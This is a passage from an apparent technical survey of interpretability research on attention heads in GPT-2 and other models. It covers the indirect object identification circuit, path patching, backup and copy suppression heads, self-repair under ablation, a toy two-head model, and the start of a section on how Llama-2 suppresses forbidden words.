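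The cosines, the values of $\lambda$ and the sharpness scores all come from speech positions. In written text, a word usually takes up only one or two positions, so there is less repetition for a pair to cancel. The two heads may still oppose each other there, since their output matrices are the same as for speech, but their queries could match quite different tokens. Running the same measurements on ordinary text would show whether the pairs cancel noise there too or only when the input is as repetitive as speech.

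## Ruling out the wrong name: GPT-2 small and a two-head model

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". Both names are in the text, so a model that only copies names could pick either. To answer correctly, the model must also rule out "John", who is already the giver. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, does this. Some of its heads copy names to the output, and earlier heads direct the copying heads' attention away from the repeated name. A far smaller model trained only on this task appears to combine two heads so that the wrong name cancels out.

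Researchers call the task indirect object identification, after the grammatical role of the missing name. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit exceeded the repeated name's by 3.56 on average and was higher in 99.3% of them. The right name's average probability was only 49%, since other words can also follow "to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of just 79.7% for the same model, probably because the right name had to beat the whole vocabulary rather than one other name.

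### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that do most of the work. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero. The main steps, in the order in which the model carries them out, are these:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John". Others, which are induction heads, attend to the word after it, "and". Both kinds write information about the position of the first "John" into the residual stream at the second.
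2. At the last word, "to", four inhibiting heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They move the information they find there to the residual stream at "to".
3. Three name-copying heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) compute their queries from the stream at "to", which now includes the output of the inhibiting heads. They attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and raise its logit.
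4. Two negative heads (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit and so work against the right answer.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads make the model less confident, which limits its loss when it is wrong.

### Path patching

Replacing a head's output changes the input to every later layer, so ordinary activation patching can't tell whether the head acts on the logits directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate these routes. To test whether head 8.6 acts through the queries of the name-copying heads, for example, one proceeds as follows:

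1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Paul gave a drink to". Save all activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with 8.6's output from the three-name version, and hold every other head's output at its original value. Record the queries that the name-copying heads would now compute.
3. Run the original sentence once more, replace only those queries, and measure the difference between the logits of the two names.

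Any change in the last step comes from the route between head 8.6 and those queries. That route may pass through MLPs, which the method recomputes, but not through other heads.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. Only a few late heads had large direct effects on them. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 reduced the logit difference, and replacing that of 10.7 or 11.10 increased it. The four inhibiting heads had large effects through the name-copying heads' queries. When the researchers patched all four at once, the name-copying heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers then traced the inhibiting heads' values back to the heads that detect the repetition.

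The researchers also checked that the name-copying heads copy names in general. They passed the model's early representation of each name through a head's OV circuit and the unembedding. The name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time for the name-copying heads, and less than 20% of the time for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the OV matrix, the name's logit was in the top five 98% of the time for the negative heads and 12% of the time for an average head.

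Ablation confirmed that the four inhibiting heads matter. When Wang and colleagues ran the circuit without them, the logit difference was only 0.24. Restoring head 8.10 alone raised it to 1.01, and restoring head 7.3 alone raised it to 0.43.

### Less attention or a lower logit

In GPT-2 small, the inhibiting heads mainly change where later heads attend, and the logits change as a result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which the language model GPT-5 makes the easy mistake of describing an inhibiting head as one that lowers the logit of "John".

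The two mechanisms have different effects. Suppose a name-copying head gives attention scores of 3 to "Mary", 3 to the first "John" and 0 to one other source, and that full attention to a name adds 10 to that name's logit. The table compares lowering John's attention score by 3 with lowering John's logit by 3.

| | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 4.88 | 4.88 | 0 |
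| Attention score of "John" lowered by 3 | 9.09 | 0.45 | 8.64 |
| Logit of "John" lowered by 3 | 4.88 | 1.88 | 3 |

Because attention weights sum to one, the attention that "John" loses goes mostly to "Mary", whose logit nearly doubles. A suppressing head lowers the logit of "John" but leaves that of "Mary" unchanged. But inhibition works only through heads that would otherwise have copied "John". If those heads were missing, or if an MLP raised the logit of "John", an inhibiting head could not correct this, while a suppressing head could still lower the logit.

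An inhibiting head can also rule out a word by its position, without identifying the word. To find out which kind of information the four heads send, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. In some, the position information pointed to "Mary" instead of the first "John". In others, the repeated name was "Mary" or an unrelated name. The table gives the resulting logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

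| Name information | Position of the first "John" | Position of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| "John" | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The six values are close to $2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$, where $P$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. When position and name both point to "Mary", the model ranks "John" above "Mary" by almost as much as it had ranked "Mary" above "John". Taking the heads' outputs from sentences with a longer opening barely changed the result (3.57 instead of 3.56), so the position information probably encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John".

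Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found the position signal in the weights. The OV matrix of a head in GPT-2 small is a sum of 64 simple matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. In most of the inhibiting heads, one of these matrices matched the QK circuit of the name-copying head 9.9 far better than the rest. In head 8.6, its match was five standard deviations above average. Deleting that matrix from one head generally reduced head 9.9's preference for attending to "Mary" over the first "John" by 7% to 14%, although deleting it from head 7.3 had little effect.

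The researchers then replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with multiples of the direction that its piece writes. Low multiples made head 9.9 avoid the first name and high multiples made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. The direction came from the weights and contained no information about the sentence, so this is strong evidence for a signal about order. Swapping only these directions between matched sentences removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average, but it reversed the answer in only 35% of cases.

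### Backup heads and an incomplete account

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-copying heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up for the loss. The researchers selected eight of these and called them backup heads. They suggested that the model had learned to compensate because dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network, favors robustness. After the ablation, the negative heads also pushed less against the right answer, and head 10.7 began to support it.

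Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later heads do not switch on at all. They changed the output of 9.6 and 9.9 in steps instead of removing the two heads. The steps ran from the normal output, through a midpoint that favours neither name, to the output for the same sentence with the names exchanged. In seven of the ten later heads in the published circuit, the contribution to the right answer rose in nearly a straight line as the signal from 9.6 and 9.9 weakened. If a head started working only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then rise.

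The slope for the negative head 10.7 was −0.886, seven times as steep as the next steepest. The backup heads that followed the straight line had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Much of the apparent repair therefore comes from weaker opposition when there is less to oppose. The response of the other negative head, 11.10, was curved at first but became nearly straight once the researchers also controlled 10.7, through which it receives much of the signal. The test covers ten heads on one task, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their check measurements lay between the fitted points, so a different smooth curve might fit just as well.

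This kind of repair makes it hard to establish that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of everything outside their circuit with its average over three-name sentences, and the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. But when they searched for sets of heads to remove from both the circuit and the full model, they found some that left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, a gap almost as large as the original difference. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. It came closer because it left out heads that work against the answer, so the closer score doesn't show that it explains the model better.

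The 87% also depends on how the circuit is tested. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out that Wang and colleagues described the circuit as connections between heads but tested it by replacing whole heads. They also left the MLPs in place. Without any MLP after the first layer, the model preferred the wrong name by 1.1.

A prediction based on the circuit was more successful. If the model relies on repetition, mentioning "Mary" a second time should make it prefer the wrong name more often. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with only 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead. The inhibiting heads attended to both the second "Mary" and the second "John", which fits this explanation, although the researchers did not analyse these sentences further.

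### The same heads in a second task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which is larger than GPT-2 small, and compared it with the circuit for another task. The prompt for that task gives a solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

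They found a similar circuit for names in GPT-2 Medium, but its negative head, 19.1, helps the model by attending to the repeated name and lowering that name's logit. This head had the largest direct effect of any head on the logit difference. GPT-2 Medium thus uses both methods to rule out the wrong name, since its inhibiting heads redirect attention and its suppressing head acts on the logit. One inhibiting head, 12.3, does both, as it also slightly lowers the logits of words it attends to.

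The name and colour tasks shared 25 of 32 important heads, or 78%. By comparison, only 3 of the 18 components used to complete a year with a later one were also in the name circuit. But the heads missing from the colour circuit were the three inhibiting heads and the negative head. The overlap is therefore evidence that the model reuses heads that detect repetition and copy words, and not evidence that it reuses heads that suppress tokens.

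The inhibiting heads were active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours in the question but was right only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that inhibition would help if it were aimed at the wrong colours, so they forced the three inhibiting heads and the negative head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

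| Heads redirected to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibiting heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new mistakes. The copying heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The experiment shows that the connection from inhibiting heads to copying heads works on text with different words and grammar. It does not show that GPT-2 Medium could solve the task this way by itself, because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the information about which object the question concerns reaches the final position too late for the inhibiting heads to use it.

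There is some evidence that inhibiting heads are also useful on other text without intervention. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues report that on ordinary web pages, the inhibiting heads of GPT-2 small are active mainly in lists and other places where the text should avoid repetition. They also gave the model a list of objects, then the same list reordered with one missing, and asked for the missing object. The heads attended to the repeated objects. When the researchers set three of the heads' signals according to the position of the right answer, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieved with four. With about nine or more objects, the settings that selected each one began to break up into small fragments, so the signal seems able to represent only a limited number of positions.

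### A model with two heads

Adhikari, whose two-head model was mentioned with the exclusive-or example, asked how little a model needs to do the name task. Each sequence has three names between a start marker and an end marker. "John Mary John" should lead to "Mary", and "John Mary Mary" to "John". Six names give 30 ordered pairs, and either name in a pair can be repeated, which makes 60 sequences. The models have no MLPs, and their residual stream has only eight dimensions.

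A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names in the sequence a probability of about 50%. To see why one head struggles, suppose it treats all names alike and distributes its attention by position. If it raises the logit of each name it attends to, the repeated name is raised at least as much as the right one, so the best the head can do is ignore the repetition and leave the two names tied. If it lowers the logits instead, the right name ends up above the repeated one but below the four names that are not in the sequence.

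With two heads of half the size, the model got all 60 sequences right. Every training batch contained all 60, so this score doesn't measure how the model would handle unfamiliar sequences.

Adhikari projected each head's output onto directions for the correct name, the incorrect name, their sum and their difference. The first head, which attends to the first two names, was closest to the sum. The second was closest to the difference. If $c$ and $i$ are vectors that raise the logits of the correct and the incorrect name, the two outputs add up to

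$$(c + i) + (c - i) = 2c.$$

The wrong name cancels and the right name doubles. If the heads write with different strengths, the result is

$$\alpha(c + i) + \beta(c - i) = (\alpha + \beta)\,c + (\alpha - \beta)\,i.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.7$, the total is $1.7c + 0.3i$, so the cancellation is incomplete but the right name still scores highest. The gap between the two names, $2\beta$, comes entirely from the second head, while the first head only raises both names above the other four.

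This arithmetic suggests the account is too simple. If the second head wrote $c - i$, it could solve the task alone, because the right name would have a positive logit, the wrong name a negative one and absent names zero. Yet a single head with twice as many dimensions did not learn to do that. Adhikari acknowledges that the division between the heads is not clean, because the second head's output also has components along the correct name and along the sum. Ablating each head in turn would show what it contributes, but Adhikari does not report this test for the two-head model.

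### How the second head could find the right name

According to Adhikari, the second head attends to the repetition and to whichever of the first two names is not repeated. In a one-layer model, the head's attention cannot pick out the unrepeated name in every sequence. The query always comes from the same end marker, and each key depends only on the name at a position and on the position itself. The third name therefore does not affect the scores of the first two, or the ratio between their weights after softmax. If the head attends more to "Mary" than to "John" in "John Mary John", it must also do so in "John Mary Mary", where "John" is the answer.

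Averaging over many sequences can still produce the reported pattern. Suppose the head gives "Mary" a score 6 higher than "John" and adds 3 to the score of any name in the third position.

| Sequence | Weight on first name | Weight on second name | Weight on third name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary John Mary | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.952 |
| John Mary John | 0.002 | 0.950 | 0.047 |
| Average | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.500 |

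Although its average attention seems divided between the repeated name and the name that occurs once, in each sequence the head attends to "Mary", and to the second occurrence if "Mary" is repeated. This resembles the ranking heads in the toy model with pairs of signal tokens. The position it attends to shows whether the preferred name is the repeated one, and the head could use the position part of the value to favour either the higher-ranked or the lower-ranked names. The first head would ensure that only the two names in the sequence compete.

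This explanation is a conjecture, but one of Adhikari's experiments fits it. When all names had the same averaged embedding, which removes any ranking, the second head attended mainly to the third name, while the first head's pattern stayed the same. Examining the second head's attention on individual sequences would test the idea directly.

Adhikari's other main evidence comes from eigenvalues. The first head's OV circuit looks like that of a copying head, while the second's has both positive eigenvalues and complex ones with negative real parts, which suggests a mixture of copying and reversal. This is compatible with a contrast between names but doesn't establish one. The second head's QK circuit has a large negative eigenvalue, about −17.5, which Adhikari interprets as strong suppression. But the QK eigenvalues depend on how every token attends to every other, and only attention from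 the end marker affects the answer, so they are weak evidence about how the model solves the task.

### From the small model to GPT-2

Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than a task requires because the models learn many tasks at once. This is plausible, since Merullo and colleagues found that heads in the circuit for names also take part in other tasks. But the two-head model has an easier problem as well as fewer tasks. Its names always occupy the same three positions, so one head can specialise in the first two and the other in the third. When Adhikari trained it without positional information, its accuracy was only about 70%. GPT-2 has to find the names among other words, in sentences of different lengths. Adhikari did not test longer or more varied sequences, so the experiments can't separate the effect of learning one task from that of using a fixed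 template.

The two models also rule out the wrong name at different stages. In GPT-2 small, the inhibiting heads act before the name-copying heads, so the copying heads copy little of the wrong name. The two-head model has both heads in the same layer, so any correction has to happen when their outputs are added. The closest counterpart to this in the larger models is head 19.1 of GPT-2 Medium, which lowers the repeated name's logit while other heads raise the correct name's.

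Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, so the first head can influence the second. It did so mainly through the second head's queries and keys. This is closer to what GPT-2 small does and suggests that the number of layers affects which solution a model learns. Training such models on varied sentence lengths, and then on several tasks at once, would show whether either change produces inhibition heads like those in GPT-2.

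## Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

On the name task, heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right answer, which makes them look like defects. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) studies head 10.7 (also written L10H7) on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, and finds that the head lowers the model's loss there on average. Its main role is to lower the logits of words that earlier layers predict by copying from the text. In the name task, the right answer is one of these words, so the head lowers its logit too.

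### The algorithm

The text "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war". Head 10.7 contributes to this in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred. By layer 10, the residual stream at "and" favours "love" as the next token.
2. Head 10.7 computes its query from that stream, so the prediction of "love" makes it attend back to the earlier "love".
3. Its OV circuit turns what it reads there into a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

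Without the head, the model continues with "love and love". The head similarly stops the model from repeating "Adobe" after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", where the next word is "passwords".

To see how often this happens, McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated the head and examined the 5% of tokens where it had the greatest effect, which account for half of its total benefit. They observed all three steps in 80% of a sample of these tokens. A token from the text was among the ten most likely predictions before layer 10, it was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and its logit was among the ten the head lowered most. They got the early predictions from the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model.

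Most of the benefit comes from the head's direct effect on the logits. Removing that effect raised the average loss, which is about 3.03, by 0.0102. Removing only the effects that pass through later components raised it by 0.0016.

### What the head writes

McDougall and colleagues used the first MLP's output for each token in place of its embedding when they built the token-by-token table of the head's effects on the logits, because later layers of GPT-2 small seem to identify tokens from that output. When they deleted the original embedding from the residual stream after the first MLP, the model's loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

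For 84.70% of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits are lowered most. For 98.86%, it is among the most suppressed 5%. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "their". Seeing "of" once hardly makes another "of" more likely, so there may be little copying of such words to suppress.

In real text, the head attends to more than one position, and each position contains more than its token's identity. The table leaves out both facts, so the researchers also collected pairs of positions in OpenWebText where the head gave the source position more than 10% of its attention. In 78.24% of these pairs, the source token was among the ten tokens that the head's direct effect suppressed most.

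The head often suppressed a variant of the source token more than the token itself. In 42% of the pairs, the source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not first, and in 90% of those cases the most suppressed token was a related form, such as a plural or a different capitalisation. For example, attending to "prisons" suppressed "prison" most, and attending to "keley", the second half of "Berkeley" when no space precedes the word, suppressed the full word most. Related forms have similar embeddings, with an average cosine similarity of 0.52 in these cases, but the researchers think this only partly explains the effect.

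Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same behaviour with a different method, training sparse autoencoders on the output of whole attention layers in GPT-2 small. In layer 10 they found features for copy suppression, and head 10.7 contributed most to them. They also estimate that about 90% of the model's 144 heads perform at least two tasks, so a head with one main role would be unusual.

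### What the head attends to

Copy suppression requires the head to attend to the token the model is predicting, wherever it occurs in the text. To test this from the weights, McDougall and colleagues computed the head's query from the unembedding vector of a single token, as if the residual stream contained only a prediction of that token. They compared the query with the key of every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the token's own key scored highest.

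GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head might produce this result by matching similar vectors. In that case it would attend to earlier copies of the current token, not to copies of the predicted one. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with queries that represent a token as the current input. A token's own key then typically ranked several dozen places down, so the head responds to predictions in particular. The first version of *Copy Suppression* (2023) also reports the main test for every head of GPT-2 Medium. The two heads that stood out were among the three in that model that most strongly oppose the right answer on the name task.

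### Deleting everything except copy suppression

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this account covers, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that removes everything else. It has two parts:

- *Sources.* At each destination, the ablation keeps only the 5% of source tokens that the logit lens ranks as the likeliest next tokens. It replaces what the head reads from all the others with an average.
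- *Outputs.* From each source, it keeps only the part of the head's output that lies along the source token's own unembedding vector, and only if that part lowers the token's logit.

In the example, the head can still read "love" and lower the logit of "love", but it can do almost nothing else.

The researchers compared the model's predictions before and after the ablation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they move apart. Let $\bar{D}_{\text{CSPA}}$ be the average divergence after this copy-suppression-preserving ablation, and $\bar{D}_{\text{MA}}$ the average after mean ablation of the head's whole direct effect. The share explained is

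$$1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{CSPA}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{MA}}}.$$

If removing the whole effect gave an average divergence of 0.0100 and the selective ablation gave 0.00231, the share would be 76.9%, which is the value the paper reports. The table also lists the results of several variants.

| What the researchers restricted | Measure | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Sources only | KL divergence | 95.2% |
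| Outputs only | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Sources and outputs | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Sources and outputs | Average change in loss | 82% |
| Sources and outputs | Average size of the change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recomputed from the predicted token alone | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted corrections | KL divergence | 61% |

The 76.9% is a ratio of two averages, not the share of tokens on which the head suppresses copying. Tokens on which the head has a large effect contribute most to both averages. Among the 1% of tokens where mean ablation changed the predictions most, the figure is 88.1%.

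The share is 82% when measured by the average change in loss, because errors cancel when the ablation makes the loss too high on one token and too low on another. Using the absolute value of each change lowers the share to 45%. McDougall and colleagues attribute the low figure to the many tokens on which the head isn't very useful.

Many other heads in the last three layers also score above 50% on this test, although none scores as high as head 10.7. The ablation can preserve much of a head's effect even if copy suppression is not its main role, because it keeps 5% of the source tokens, which is still many in a long text, and leaves the head's attention weights on them unchanged. The ablation also does not test whether the head attends to a token because the model is predicting it.

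### The gap in the account of the query

The last two rows of the table show that the head's attention to a token depends on more than the prediction of that token. McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention score for each source token using only the part of the residual stream along that token's unembedding vector. This version explained only 25% of the head's effect. Including the vectors of related words, and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, raised the share to 61%. In 39 of the 57 worst remaining failures out of 6,000 cases, the head attended most to a capitalised word.

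The name task shows the same gap. The name-copying heads supply much of the signal that makes head 10.7 attend to the right name. When the researchers split that signal, the part along the name's unembedding vector contributed slightly less than the part perpendicular to it, and they do not know what the perpendicular part represents. On ordinary text, the two parts tended to matter in the same places, which suggests that the head is not doing an unrelated job when it uses the perpendicular part. But the simplest description, in which the head finds the predicted next token using only the unembedding vectors, is incomplete. McDougall and colleagues list this as one of the work's two main limitations, together with uncertainty about how far the results transfer to other models. Their account also does not predict how strongly the head will act in a given context.

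### Calibration

A head can reduce the average loss while making most of the affected predictions worse. Suppose a model gives a copied word a probability of 90%, but the word is right only 70% of the time. Its average loss on this choice is

$$-0.7 \ln 0.9 - 0.3 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.76.$$

Lowering the word's logit by 1.35 reduces its probability to 70% and the average loss to 0.61. The loss rises in the seven cases out of ten where the word is correct, but it falls by more in the other three. This fits the observation that head 10.7 raises the loss on almost as many tokens as it lowers it. It also explains how the head can look purely harmful on a narrow set of sentences where copying is always correct, such as those in the name task.

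McDougall and colleagues measured overconfidence by comparing the probabilities the model assigns with how often it is right. Most heads increase overconfidence through their direct effect, but head 10.7 clearly reduces it, as do heads 11.10 and 8.10. These three heads also spread out the output distribution, while most others concentrate it. The paper mistakenly states that the model becomes underconfident when head 10.7's direct effect is removed. Since the paper's own measurements show that this head reduces overconfidence, removing its effect must make the model more overconfident.

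The calibration results do not establish why training produces such a head. The researchers offer three theories:

- Training favours a component that limits confidence, as Wang and colleagues guessed, because extreme confidence in one token brings little further benefit even when it is right.
- Words that have occurred once are likely to occur again. Early layers learn to copy them crudely, and a later head learns to correct the excess.
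- With a shared embedding and unembedding matrix, the current token tends to predict itself, and something has to counteract that.

The last theory cannot be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found suppressing heads, though weaker ones, in the Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices. The Pythia models were also trained without dropout, so such heads can form without it.

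### Evidence from training and from a toy model

McDougall and colleagues proposed testing the theory of crude copying by looking at models partway through training to see whether suppressing heads appear as copying develops. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did this for the name task. Early in training, Pythia models go through a phase of preferring the repeated name. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 32% of the time, although its general predictions were improving. Several heads were already copying the repeated name. When the researchers substituted the other name at the position these heads read from, the heads' output changed to match.

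In the finished model, head 8.9 gives the second mention of the repeated name 93% of its attention and strongly lowers the name's logit. At step 2,000 of training, it gave that position less than 1% of its attention and had almost no effect on the logit. By step 3,000, its attention to that position had reached 85%. Dahiya and Blondin then copied only the finished head's weights into the model from step 2,000. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value. In the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models, the same transplant moved the logit difference 68% and 41% of the way to its final value.

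The theory of crude copying predicts this order of events, but the theory about overconfidence is also compatible with it, since a model must copy before it can copy too confidently. Dahiya and Blondin acknowledge that they have not shown that copying causes suppression to develop. Showing this would require changing how copying develops and observing the effect on the suppressing head. They also did not test whether head 8.9 attends to the name because earlier layers predict it, which McDougall and colleagues' definition of copy suppression requires.

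In a toy model, a suppressing head made predictions more confident, which raises a doubt about the calibration explanation. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with two heads to sort lists of numbers. On some training data, one head learned to copy numbers and the other, with a similar attention pattern, learned to lower the logits of the numbers it attended to. Mean-ablating the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged but raised the loss slightly and spread out the predictions. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that such heads lower confidence where copying is often wrong, as in GPT-2, and raise it where copying is nearly always right.

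They point out that the comparison with GPT-2 is limited because both heads are in the same layer, so the suppressing head cannot receive the copying head's output. The two heads have opposite OV circuits, but the model lacks the step in which a prediction attracts attention. This arrangement is closer to the opposite pairs in the regression models than to head 10.7. It also depended on how much the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the data varied. When they varied less, training nearly switched off one head, and when they varied more, the two heads divided the numbers between them.

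### Self-repair

Head 10.7 suppresses predictions made in earlier layers, so removing the component that made a prediction also removes the suppression. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting $0.7x$. With $x = 2$, the net effect is 0.6. Ablating the earlier component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.6 rather than the 2 that direct logit attribution assigns to that component, and the difference of 1.4 looks like self-repair.

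McDougall and colleagues measured this on the name task by ablating the three name-copying heads. For every later component $c$, let $x_c$ be its direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation and $y_c$ its contribution afterwards. Its share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}.$$

A head that goes from −1.4 to 0 thus counts as contributing +1.4, even though it now writes nothing. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the repair. To check the cause, the researchers replaced only the input these two heads receive from the name-copying heads, using values from sentences with unrelated names. Head 10.7 then gave the right name just 0.08 more attention than the first mention of the repeated name, and for head 11.10 the difference was nearly zero.

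Much of the remaining repair comes from the backup heads. Unlike copy suppression heads, they attend less to a name that the name-copying heads have already copied, and they raise the logit of whatever they attend to. When the copying stops, they attend to the name more and copy it themselves. The part of the signal along the name's unembedding vector had little effect on most of them, so they must rely on other information.

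Head 11.10 also suppresses copying, though less than 10.7 does, and McDougall and colleagues did not analyse it in the same detail. When 10.7 lowers a prediction, it leaves less for 11.10 to suppress, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more. To test this, the researchers blocked 10.7's output from reaching later components but kept its direct effect on the logits, so that both heads could suppress the same word. This is the ablation that raised the loss by 0.0016. The increase was half as large when they let only 11.10 receive 10.7's output.

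Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text. They resample-ablated individual heads and compared the fall in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the model has made up for the other 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families, on the tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, in which case ablating the head improved the prediction.

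Some of the repair occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where no later component could have responded. Its source is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so the new number $S'$ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. The change in a logit $\ell$ is

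$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d,$$

where $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the stream becomes short enough that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% rescaling has compensated for more than half of the loss. On average this effect made up roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution, a figure that Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough indication only.

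Self-repair therefore includes at least one effect that is a by-product of the ablation. Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the stream most. They also note that repair is usually partial, so ablation will still identify most of the important heads even when it understates their effects. Ablation is most likely to give misleading results for heads of borderline importance and for heads whose loss the model compensates for almost completely.

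### A head that avoids copies of the current token

Head 1.5 in GPT-2 small also suppresses tokens, but it does so in its attention rather than its output. It attends to words of the same category as the current one, for example from "red" to "blue" and "green", or from "cat" to "dog". But it gives hardly any attention to the current token itself or to earlier copies of it. If the text contains no other word of the category, the head attends to the BOS token at the beginning. Head 10.7, by contrast, has to attend to a token to suppress it.

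Oddly, "red" matches "blue" better than it matches "red". The QK circuit can achieve this by rewarding a match in what tokens have in common and penalising a match in what is specific to each. Suppose "red" is the vector (3, 2, 0) and "blue" is (3, 0, 2), where the first number represents being a colour and the other two identify which colour. Let the attention score be the product of the first numbers minus the products of the second and third. From "red", "blue" then scores 9, while "red" itself scores $9 - 4 = 5$. Suppose the BOS token always scores 7. When "blue" is present, it gets 87% of the attention, the BOS token gets 12% and "red" gets 2%. When "blue" is absent, the BOS token gets 88%.

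The penalties in this example correspond to negative eigenvalues of the symmetric part of the QK matrix, which alone determines how a token scores against itself. In head 1.5, 33 of the 64 eigenvalues examined are negative. That count proves little, since about half would be negative in a random matrix too, so changing the eigenvalues is a better test. Multiplying the negative eigenvalues by 1.1 reduced tokens' attention to themselves, and setting the eigenvalues to zero or reversing their sign increased it, while the grouping by category remained.

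## Suppressing heads in larger models: forbidden words and in-context answers

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small lowers the logits of words that the model would otherwise copy. Chat models face a related task when someone forbids them to use a word. Soon after the first version of *Copy Suppression*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, looked for the components that do this in Llama-2, a family of chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. (This is a different team from the one that traced the name task.)

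### Forbidding the right answer

In each prompt, the model must complete a fact truthfully in one word without saying a forbidden word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the forbidden word is either "California", which makes the two instructions conflict, or a wrong answer such as "Florida". Forbidding the right answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with forbidding a wrong one. However, the researchers kept only facts for which the odds fell at least a hundredfold, so they studied cases where suppression works.

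In the 7-billion-parameter model, the residual stream at the last position is the sum of 1,057 outputs: 1,024 from heads, 32 from MLPs and one from the original embedding. To rank them, the researchers ran each fact once with the right answer forbidden (run C) and once with a wrong answer forbidden (run F). They then took the sum from run F, exchanged one output $r_i$ for its counterpart from run C, and measured the change in the log odds of the right answer:

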